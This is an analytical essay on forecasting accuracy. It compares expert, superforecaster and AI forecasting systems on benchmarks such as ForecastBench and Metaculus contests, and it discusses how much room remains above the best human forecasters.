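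The rule in the second row is hard to beat because it uses the true base rate, which nobody could have known at the time. Even so, experts on nuclear weapons had half the rule's error at 25 years. On borders, expertise made no difference, and forecasters' error was about a third lower than the rule's at 5 years but only about an eighth lower at 25.

Brier scores exaggerate how fast forecasting skill declined, because they also depend on the base rate, which rose with the horizon. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues therefore measured discrimination directly in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, by calculating how often a forecaster would give a higher probability to a case that changed than to one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. On nuclear questions, the rate fell only from 98% at 5 years to 97% at 25 for experts, and from 93% to 89% for non-experts.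 On border questions, it fell from 86% to about 75% for both groups.

Some people did foresee events 25 years ahead, and knowledge of the subject helped them. But the evidence is thinner than the number of forecasts suggests, because the positive nuclear cases at 25 years came from just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Pakistan tested its weapons within weeks of India. Experts gave each of the three a 71 to 75% chance on average, while non-experts gave them 51 to 54%. Experts also gave Iran 52%, more than non-experts did. Tetlock and colleagues found that the experts' lead would have grown slightly if Iran had tested a weapon.

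Many of the questions were also easy. About 65% of the probabilities were zero, partly because the scale had no steps between zero and 10%, and ruling out a country such as Sweden took no expertise. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the experts still led on the difficult cases alone. They also fitted curves to the scores and projected that nuclear forecasters would beat a constant 50% forecast even a century ahead. That is a low bar, because a forecaster who always says that nothing will change beats 50% as long as fewer than a quarter of the cases change.

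To explain why expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons but not borders, Tetlock and colleagues adopt political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that experts gain an edge when causes are regular but not obvious to everyone. A state needs certain materials, engineers and motives to build a nuclear weapon, and a specialist can check whether it has them. Borders move for many local reasons, and someone who understands Quebec may know little about Eritrea. If Treisman is right, greater intelligence should help most in fields with regular causes that are hard to work out. It would add little to forecasts about borders unless the forecaster could master dozens of local situations.

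The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war, and their answers show a difference in reasoning that the scores miss. If the risk in each period is f and stays constant, the chance of at least one war in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

The nuclear experts gave an average risk of 5% over ten years, which compounds to 40% over a century, the same as the average they gave for a century. The non-experts gave 13% for ten years, which compounds to 75%, but their average for a century was 42%. Compounding an average is only a rough check, and the risk need not be constant, but the non-experts seem to have paid too little attention to the length of time. The experts also got better scores because no war happened by 2022. If one had, they would have scored worse than the non-experts, so these scores are very weak evidence of who judged the risk correctly.

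### The underestimation of AI progress

Superforecasters usually forecast more accurately than subject specialists, but not on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups to forecast threats to humanity and some nearer-term events in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. The participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, yet neither group persuaded the other much.

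The extinction forecasts won't resolve for decades, but some shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. In July of that year, AI systems earned a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to this result and to the scores AI reached on three standard tests, as reported in a follow-up by the institute.

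| Outcome by 2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups gave all four outcomes too low a probability, and the superforecasters' estimates were lower than the experts' each time. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of all four occurring would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts', so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast the same kind of software improves. If one surprise caused them all, the combined probability could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.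 The results would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

Forecasters underestimated AI again four years later. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that follows forecasting research, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. On 8 September, Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

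The 5% estimate was reasonable for a forecaster who relied on the history of the seven problems. Mathematicians had solved one in the 26 years since the prizes were announced, which implies about a 4% chance of a solution per year, and AI had solved none. A forecaster could instead have used how often AI had soon solved mathematical tests that it failed at first, which would have suggested a much higher probability. Choosing between these base rates requires a view about why AI was improving.

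### One miss or a better theory

In one of two explanations Astral Codex Ten sets out, some experts see nothing unusual in the errors forecasters have made about AI since 2022. Even good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and because AI abilities improve together, these errors may amount to one large error. On this view, there is no reason to expect the next error to be in the same direction.

For a long time, people who trusted trends in computing expected too much of AI, and cautious forecasters would have been more accurate. Kurzweil, for example, expected telephones that translated between languages in the early 2000s, but Luu judges that such translation was still hopeless in 2010. Lists of forecasts that were too low also tend to leave out those that were too high.

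Forecasters had several years to learn, but like economists before a recession, they seem to have revised their forecasts too slowly. The 2026 miss came a year after the Olympiad result, so it is hard to count the two as one surprise.

The other explanation is that superforecasters' usual method, which is to start with a base rate and adjust it slightly for the case at hand, works less well for AI than reasoning from a theory. The relevant theory is the scaling laws, which are patterns in how a model's errors shrink as developers use more data and computing power. In 2022, people who trusted those laws had a reason to expect rapid progress that they would not have found in the history of mathematics.

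This probably explains part of the record, but it can't explain all of it. Scaling laws are used to predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, and predicting a gold medal from that takes further judgement. The domain experts were well placed to know about the laws, yet they gave the medal less than a 10% chance. Kurzweil also had a theory based on trends, and it failed in medicine, in economics and for many years in AI. The successful predictions based on scaling stand out partly because that trend continued.

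If the errors were one large miss, deep understanding of AI gives no lasting advantage, and it makes sense to keep trusting people with good general records. A more intelligent forecaster would have been surprised too. If theory does better, understanding is most valuable where history offers no close precedent, and the best forecasters could have done much better there. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad had a Brier score of 0.95, while someone whose understanding of AI justified even 50% would have scored 0.25. The nuclear forecasts also suggest this, since experts who understood the causes kept their lead for 25 years.

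Understanding of this kind is more than optimism about AI. Astral Codex Ten asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute whether telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress would correct its forecasts. They said that it just raises its estimates on every question about AI, without really working out what fast progress would imply. Such understanding is also hard to recognise in advance. In 2022 an official choosing between the superforecasters and the specialists would have had good reason to prefer the superforecasters, who had better records. The superforecasters themselves had barely changed their minds after hearing the specialists' arguments for four months.

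## AI forecasters against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters did badly on questions about AI, but they are the usual standard for judging AI forecasters because of their record on other subjects. AI forecasters are systems built on language models that research a question and give a probability. In mid-2025, the best of these systems still clearly lost to skilled human forecasters. By the summer of 2026, two separate tests found no detectable difference between them.

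### How an AI forecaster works

A language model will give a probability for almost any event, but by itself it has no information about what happened after its training, so developers build a research process around it. A system from the company Cassi AI led the ForecastBench rankings in July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it first splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries, then collects documents and discards the old and irrelevant ones. For a question about whether a company will apply to list its shares by March, the smaller questions might be how long such applications usually take and what the company has recently told reporters.

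*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs and measures how much each step adds. The system runs ten agents, which are copies of a model that work independently. Each agent decides what to look up, using the results of one search to choose the next.

The agents also need a base rate. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, runs dozens of simple bots on the same written instructions. It tells them to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the question could turn out yes and one way no. It also tells them that the world usually changes slowly. The human forecaster behind Telling the Future, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI's main advantage is in base rates. People often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI system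 can do the analysis. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

The ten agents often disagree because one misses an important article or starts from the wrong base rate. Averaging their forecasts helps a good deal. Alur and colleagues tried having another model read all ten and pick the best or write a better one, but this did worse than averaging because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a "supervisor" that looks for the facts the agents disagree about and runs new searches to settle them. Its forecast replaces the average only when it has high confidence in the change.

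The last step is calibration. Language models' forecasts are too close to 50%, so a model may give 60% when the evidence justifies 85%. Like the Good Judgment Project, the Bridgewater system corrects this by raising the odds to a power. Bridgewater's exponent is √3, which turns a forecast of 70% into 81%.

| Version of the system | Brier score on 498 ForecastBench questions |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.123 |
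| Search, a single forecast | 0.118 |
| Search, average of ten forecasts | 0.114 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| With the supervisor and calibration | 0.108 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.111 |

The system was slightly behind the superforecasters until its last step, a one-line arithmetic correction that uses no new information. Alur and colleagues found that their system stayed slightly ahead even when they applied the same kind of correction to the superforecasters' median and chose the version that helped the humans most. Neither gap is large enough to rule out luck.

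The events in this test had already happened, so a search could reveal the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results did. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that looked badly affected, the score got worse by only 0.0007, so leaks probably don't explain the result.

The British startup Mantic gives its system data from behind paywalls, according to the Hindustan Times. Developers can also test a system on past events by giving it only information available at the time, scoring its forecasts, changing its instructions and trying again. People can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know.

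### Level with superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain that half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. One was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. The other half are "market" questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

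Forecasters answer different questions, so the benchmark adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from all forecasters' scores. For market questions, the benchmark uses the market's own Brier score as the measure of difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reconstructs the calculation for the superforecasters. On their 57 resolved market questions, they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, so they beat the market by 0.017.

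In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081, and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that of always answering 50%, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and Bastani and colleagues projected that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had answered none of the same questions, so the comparison relied on other models that had answered some questions from each set.

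AI forecasters matched the best human forecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that it could not statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A high p-value doesn't prove equality, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

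Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. That is more impressive than a lead on dataset questions, where quickly looking up a lot of numbers helps.

### Contests with professionals

Metaculus compares AI with people more directly. Several times since 2024, it has given the same questions to AI bots and to ten "Pros", people it selects for their excellent records on the site. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of these. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that no bot could get in through luck on the 99. It then combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median.

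On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability),

and for a no it uses the probabilities of no. Zero means a draw, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
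| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the interval is a rough estimate based on the p-value of 0.935. A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 57% when the Pros gave it 70%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8%.

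The bots showed no clear improvement in the first four seasons, then nearly caught up with the Pros in less than a year. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI models would pass the Pros only by mid-2027. Better models explain part of the jump. Better research processes probably explain some of the rest, since the best of Metaculus's own simple bots ranked second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 the following spring.

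The Pros still looked stronger as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten. The spring ranking added up points, which was a little unfair to bots that had missed questions. One of them, Preseen-Chestnut, answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th, although its average score would have put it among the Pros. Adding more bots to a team didn't help. In summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so, as in the Good Judgment Project, a few good forecasters did better than a large crowd.

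On 5 September 2026, an AI beat the human entrants to win Metaculus's seasonal Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone. It was the first AI to win the Cup, and other AIs finished second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the AI and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

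The Cup is weaker evidence than the contests with Pros, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters. Its scoring also rewards forecasters for staying closest to the truth for longest. A bot can answer every question on the first day and check the news daily, but most people don't have time to do this. In the spring Cup, only 54 of 1,130 human entrants forecast more than three quarters of the questions. Persistence is a real advantage, as it was in the Good Judgment Project, but it is different from better judgement.

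### An old baseline and people working alone

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while AI developers have kept submitting better systems. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated little, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally forecast. Both practices were associated with greater accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

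The difficulty adjustment is meant to make old and new forecasts comparable, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, though no results seem to have appeared by early December.

The published index can also mislead in comparisons between dates. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the adjusted Brier score with the average difficulty of the question pool added back. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and hadn't changed. The newer questions were harder, which lowered everyone's index.

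Much of Good Judgment's objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests. Their human forecasts are new each season, and the Pros have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots caught up there too. But the Pros don't keep updating for months after a question closes, and nobody has yet tested AI against an elite team that does. Such a team would be expensive. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

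Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. One "market" question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, whereas Good Judgment's clients ask about unfamiliar political risks. The company says AI models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small.

### Copying the market

A forecaster who sees a prediction market's price can get a good score by repeating it. ForecastBench gives the price to most of the systems in its main ranking. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Its score on those questions is therefore little evidence of its own forecasting ability.

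Dominus tested how common this problem is by comparing 527 entries with the price they had been shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some entries will beat the price by luck. ForecastBench's own simple models had an index of about 52 without the price and 68 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have given them 71.

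Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the price, with indexes of 76.6 and 75.6. Tested alone, each beat it by more than luck would easily explain, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate test because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is a good reason for the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi because it already topped the ranking, partly on the same forecasts, so Cassi's p-value is too low.

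These results show that Cassi's system didn't match the superforecasters just by copying market prices, because a system that only repeated the prices would have finished well below them. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

An AI forecaster can do well without copying market prices. Alur and colleagues tested their system without giving it the market price and blocked its access to the main prediction-market sites. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.085 and the market price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). The system also did slightly better than the market on 64 questions that were still open when it answered, 0.100 against 0.111, but the sample is too small to rule out luck.

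Heavily traded markets are harder to beat. On 1,610 questions from such markets, the Bridgewater system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106. The AI's forecasts were less accurate than the market's, but they must have contained information that the market prices did not fully reflect.

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment reports that the AI only equalled the market and often said it was relying on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters' probability of a cut was 100%, the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's was briefly below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one widely expected cut is little evidence of better judgement.

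Superforecasters beat a heavily traded market in November 2026. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that their Brier score on 16 races was 0.086, better than Polymarket's 0.101. This assumes that the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. Most of the lead came from four states where the superforecasters were more confident of a Democratic victory than the market was, which could all reflect one correct guess about the national mood. Still, beating a heavily traded market is harder than matching a panel of people, and AI forecasters have not yet clearly done it.

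### Longer horizons and conditional questions

Almost all of this evidence is about forecasts a few months ahead. The Metaculus contests and Cup last about four months, and ForecastBench can't score a question about 2030 until the answer is known. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that people are probably still better at forecasting years ahead. Mantic is an AI forecasting company, so his claim goes against his commercial interest, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check it. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI systems to enter a contest of about 35 questions that will run for most of a year. The results will add a little evidence about longer-range forecasts.

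AI has done worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones and sometimes didn't seem to understand what a conditional question was, according to Astral Codex Ten. A year later, the institute's researchers thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions and wouldn't guess whether it was ahead of the average intelligent person. They were preparing a better test.

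Conditional questions matter because people usually want forecasts in order to choose between actions. But even a perfect conditional forecast can be misleading about what an action would cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the economy is already in recession at the time of an election. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if it is and 40% if it isn't. Next year's chance of recession is 60% if there is one already and 10% otherwise, whoever wins. Then the chance of a recession next year, given an opposition victory, is

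(0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 33%.

If the government wins, the same calculation gives 16%. The opposition looks dangerous, although in this example the election result does not affect the economy.

A forecaster can correct for this by making separate forecasts for elections with and without an existing recession. Ten such background facts give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten mentions at least one company that tries something like this, but no study of how well it works. Nobody can rerun an election with a different winner, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. If AI does well at this, its greatest practical advantage may be in answering questions that were previously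 impractical to ask, though that is speculation for now.

### The contrast with mathematics

AI made much more dramatic progress in mathematics in the same year. Besides the Navier–Stokes problem, it helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Zvi reported in *AI #196* in November that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved it. In October, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve, without human help, ten research problems whose solutions had not been published. The best system solved nine.

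Systems capable of this matched superforecasters, but they should have far outperformed them if forecasting were like mathematics. A likely reason they didn't is that a mathematician can find everything needed for a proof by thinking, while a forecaster may lack information that thinking can't supply, such as next month's inflation figures.

The two fields also differ in how much repeated attempts help. Someone who finds a correct proof can check it, so only one attempt has to succeed. If each independent attempt has a chance s of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

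1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of success, 5,000 attempts give a more than 99% chance of at least one success. But someone who makes 5,000 forecasts of the same event can't check which is best until the outcome is known, when it is too late to use it. Averaging the forecasts reduces their individual errors but leaves the errors they share. Alur and colleagues' system improved sharply when it averaged five forecasts instead of one, but only slightly more when it averaged fifteen. Having a model pick the best of ten forecasts gave no clear improvement over a single one.

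More reasoning improves forecasts. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more won in all eight. With GPT-5.1, the average score against other bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3. But the gains from more reasoning are probably smaller in forecasting than in mathematics and run out sooner.

Part of the contrast has other explanations. The best bots in the spring contest used GPT-5 series models, while First Proof tested the newer GPT-6 Astra, so some of the difference may come from a few months of progress in the models. Developers can also train a model on mathematics with immediate feedback, while most forecasts take weeks or months to resolve. The two records also measure different things. A few spectacular proofs make AI look brilliant at mathematics even if it fails on most open problems, but a forecasting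 score averages over every question, including those where the crowd was already almost certain. Even a forecaster who knew all of today's facts could not do anything on such a test as impressive as proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why parity is not yet a plateau

Parity between AI and the best human forecasters could mean either that forecasting has a ceiling near the human level or that AI is on its way past people. The results so far therefore fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, but they don't confirm it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the next year or two should show which explanation is right.

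The bots gained only one point between the two latest Metaculus contests, in spring and summer, after gaining almost 19 since mid-2025. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the scores are uncertain enough that the true change could have been anything from about six points worse to eight points better. Some slowing was also inevitable on this measure, since the bots had only about one point left to gain before they drew level with the human forecasters.

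The forecaster at Telling the Future doubts that AI forecasters are near their limit, because some of their mistakes look easy to fix. For example, AI agents can't always open web pages that people can read. This is a fair reason to expect some improvement, but we can't tell from it how much.

The evidence for a plateau would be more convincing if several generations of increasingly capable models scored no better on the same kinds of questions, in contests large enough to detect a gain of a few points. Comparing AI with people won't be enough to establish this, because top forecasters already use AI for their research. Better AI may raise human scores too, so the head-to-head score could stay near zero while both sides became more accurate.

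## How much room is left above the best forecasters

AI forecasters matched the best human forecasters in 2026. How much further they can improve depends on how close those people already were to the limit of what can be predicted. The third premise of the argument for modest advantages is that they were very close. One test of this premise is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

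In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines beat people by a wide margin only at tasks where human limitations matter a great deal. Chess is one such task because it rewards fast calculation over many steps. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, and that where a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow tools for that part and keep control of the rest. In forecasting and persuasion, they expect that most of the remaining error can't be eliminated.

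They do not estimate the irreducible error. The best-known evidence that it is large comes from a study of sports and films published 15 years earlier.

### Football, baseball and films

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, measured how much prediction markets improve on much simpler methods. They used over 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. Their baseline model for football gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, because home teams had won 58% of games over 31 years. A second model, the win-loss model, added the two teams' recent records:

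chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (R_home − R_away)/2,

where R is the share of its last 16 games that a team has won. If the home team has won 12 of 16 and the visitors 8, the formula gives 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 71%. The baseball version starts from 0.54 and uses the last 162 games.

| Method | Error in football points margin | Error in probability of a home win |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.5 | 0.49 |
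| Win-loss model | 13.7 | 0.47 |
| Average forecast in an online contest | 13.4 | 0.47 |
| Betting markets | 13.3 | 0.46 |

These errors are root mean squared errors, the square root of the average squared miss. For probabilities, that is the square root of the Brier score, so the markets' 0.46 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.21. The markets predicted the points margin only 3% better than a one-line formula. In baseball, the market and the win-loss model both had an error of 0.49, compared with 0.50 for the baseline.

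Goel and colleagues also tested whether the football market had overlooked something by combining its forecasts with information on which teams were playing. The combined forecasts were no more accurate than the market alone. That rules out a simple bias for or against particular teams, but not subtler mistakes.

For films, the researchers predicted opening-weekend takings. The baseline assumed that every film would earn the average, $8.1 million. A simple model used the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches for the film. The market was the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade with play money. The baseline was typically wrong by a factor of 6.7, the simple model by a factor of 1.99 and the market by a factor of 1.92, converted from the researchers' logarithmic scale.

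Goel and colleagues conclude that extra information and sophistication bring steeply diminishing returns, and they suggest that prediction may have severe limits. Such limits would produce results like these. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) shows that all good methods have about the same error when the available information reveals almost nothing about an outcome. But methods can also have similar errors because they miss the same things, so a near tie between a formula and a crowd doesn't show how accurate forecasts could become.

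The ceiling does have an exact definition. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) proves that, for forecasts scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome,

greatest possible gain over the base rate = H(outcome) − H(outcome, given the information),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With a long enough series of similar events, such as daily sales, a researcher can try to estimate both terms. For a single war or election, nobody can estimate the second one, so the limit exists but its value is unknown.

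### Is politics like next month's weather?

Daniel Reeves, who worked on the 2010 study, applied its lesson to AI in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026). He thinks most things we want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. A game between two top teams is roughly a coin toss, and even a very capable AI could hardly do better than a simple rule that gives the favourite a 60% chance. He therefore expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters.

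Yet Reeves expects AI to become far superhuman at most other things, so he thinks forecasting is the exception, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see chess and similar tasks as the exceptions. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, so people would learn nothing about an AI from its failure to beat them at the game. He limits his claim about forecasting to the next couple of years and accepts that a superintelligence might be different. Reeves accepts the third premise of the argument for modest advantages but rejects its conclusion. If he is right, a low ceiling on forecasting matters only to the extent that success in other work depends on forecasting.

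Politics is more predictable than next month's weather. A month ahead, weather forecasters can do little better than the seasonal averages. Superforecasters regularly do much better than chance on questions that close months later, and experts on nuclear weapons did so over 25 years.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objects that sport is a misleading example because leagues deliberately make it hard to predict. They cap what teams can spend on players and let weak teams choose new players first, since few people would watch a contest with an obvious winner. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and repeated their analysis on the 37% of football games in which a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 games faced one that had lost at least 9. The baseline's error rose to 15.1, but the win-loss model's was 13.5 and the two markets' were 13.0 and 13.2, so the markets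 still beat the win-loss model by only 2 to 4%. This supports their case, though even these games were between professional teams under the same spending cap.

Alexander also argues that 3% is the wrong way to describe the markets' lead. Knowing which teams are playing and how good they are cuts the error by 0.8 points, from 14.5 to 13.7, and the markets cut it by another 0.4, half as much. This is a fair point for football as a whole. But in the uneven games, the markets' extra gain was only a fifth to a third of the gain from knowing the teams. For films, it was about a thirtieth on the logarithmic scale, because the number of screens and searches already explained so much. Alexander thinks a 6% improvement on a logarithmic scale sounds good, but here it reduced the typical error from a factor of 1.99 to 1.92.

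His best evidence that politics differs from sport is a comparison of Brier scores. The football markets improved on a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04, while Metaculus's professional forecasters improve on it by 0.13 on questions mostly about geopolitics. The professionals have therefore removed about three times as much error as the best football forecasters could, so the ceiling for sport can't apply to them.

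This doesn't show there is much room above the professionals. Part of their 0.13 comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month (Alexander's example), which anyone could get right by assuming little will change. Football has few questions that easy. A score of about 0.12 also leaves the professionals less room to improve than the football markets have at 0.21. The third premise depends on the distance from the professionals to the ceiling, but the comparison measures their distance from a forecaster who knows nothing.

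Alexander suggests that some questions may have almost no irreducible error. For example, someone with a complete understanding of AI and economics might be able to predict whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems doubtful, because it also depends on what laws future governments pass. But he is probably right that a better understanding of causes would help more with this question than with predicting a football game.

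### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander then guesses where the ceiling is, using a Metaculus scale on which higher is better. Some of the reference points are his own rough estimates.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best AI forecaster in mid-2026 | 30 |
| Professional superforecasters | 35 |
| World's best team, in ideal conditions | 40 to 50 |
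| Perfect foresight | 100 |

Each guess, which he calls an anchor, assumes the gain still to come will resemble a past gain. The market anchor assumes the best possible AI will beat the best people by as much as prediction markets beat simple models in the 2010 study, which gives a ceiling of 56. The team anchor uses Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who say they consistently beat ordinary superforecasters. If AI beats Samotsvety by the same margin, the ceiling is 65.

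The chess anchor is based on handicaps. Chess programs can now give top players a head start worth 2.4 pawns and still play them about evenly. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns, which he estimates is three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. If the gap between the best forecasters and perfection is also three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals, the ceiling is about 85.

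Alexander illustrates these scores with a hypothetical prediction market, dominated by excellent forecasters, that is at 50% on an event that later happens. An AI at the ceiling would on average have given the event 54% under the market anchor, 56% under the team anchor and 62% under the chess anchor.

He admits that these numbers may sound disappointing, but they understate the skill involved. The AI doesn't know in advance which events will happen, so it is sometimes confident in the wrong direction, and those cases pull the average down. Suppose that it is well calibrated and that its forecasts q on such questions average 50%, with variance v. Its average forecast for the events that happen is then

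(average of q²)/0.5 = (0.25 + v)/0.5 = 0.5 + 2v.

Its Brier score on these questions is 0.25 − v, which is v better than the market's. An average of 54% therefore means an improvement of 0.02. It could achieve this by dividing the market's 50% questions into two equal groups and forecasting 64% for one and 36% for the other, if the events in each group happened at those rates.

| Anchor | Average forecast when the event happens | Improvement in Brier score | Forecasts that would achieve it |
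|---|---|---|---|
| Markets over simple models | 54% | 0.02 | 64% or 36% |
| Samotsvety over professionals | 56% | 0.03 | 67% or 33% |
| Chess programs over champions | 62% | 0.06 | 74% or 26% |

Even the lowest ceiling would leave room for a substantial gain on questions to which the best forecasters now give roughly even odds. On ForecastBench, superforecasters beat the market by 0.017, though on a different mix of questions.

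The arithmetic of the market anchor is correct. Cutting a Brier score from 0.25 to 0.23 reduces the root mean squared error by 4%, within the 3 to 6% range of the 2010 results. But there is no particular reason to expect the best AI to beat the best people by as much as gamblers once beat a formula.

The other two anchors depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. That score, 50, comes from the team's own track-record page, which Alexander describes as something of an advertisement, and a reviewer of his draft thought 40 was more realistic. With a score of 40, Samotsvety's lead over the professionals shrinks from 15 points to 5. The team anchor then gives a ceiling of 45 instead of 65, and the chess anchor adds 15 points to human performance instead of 45.

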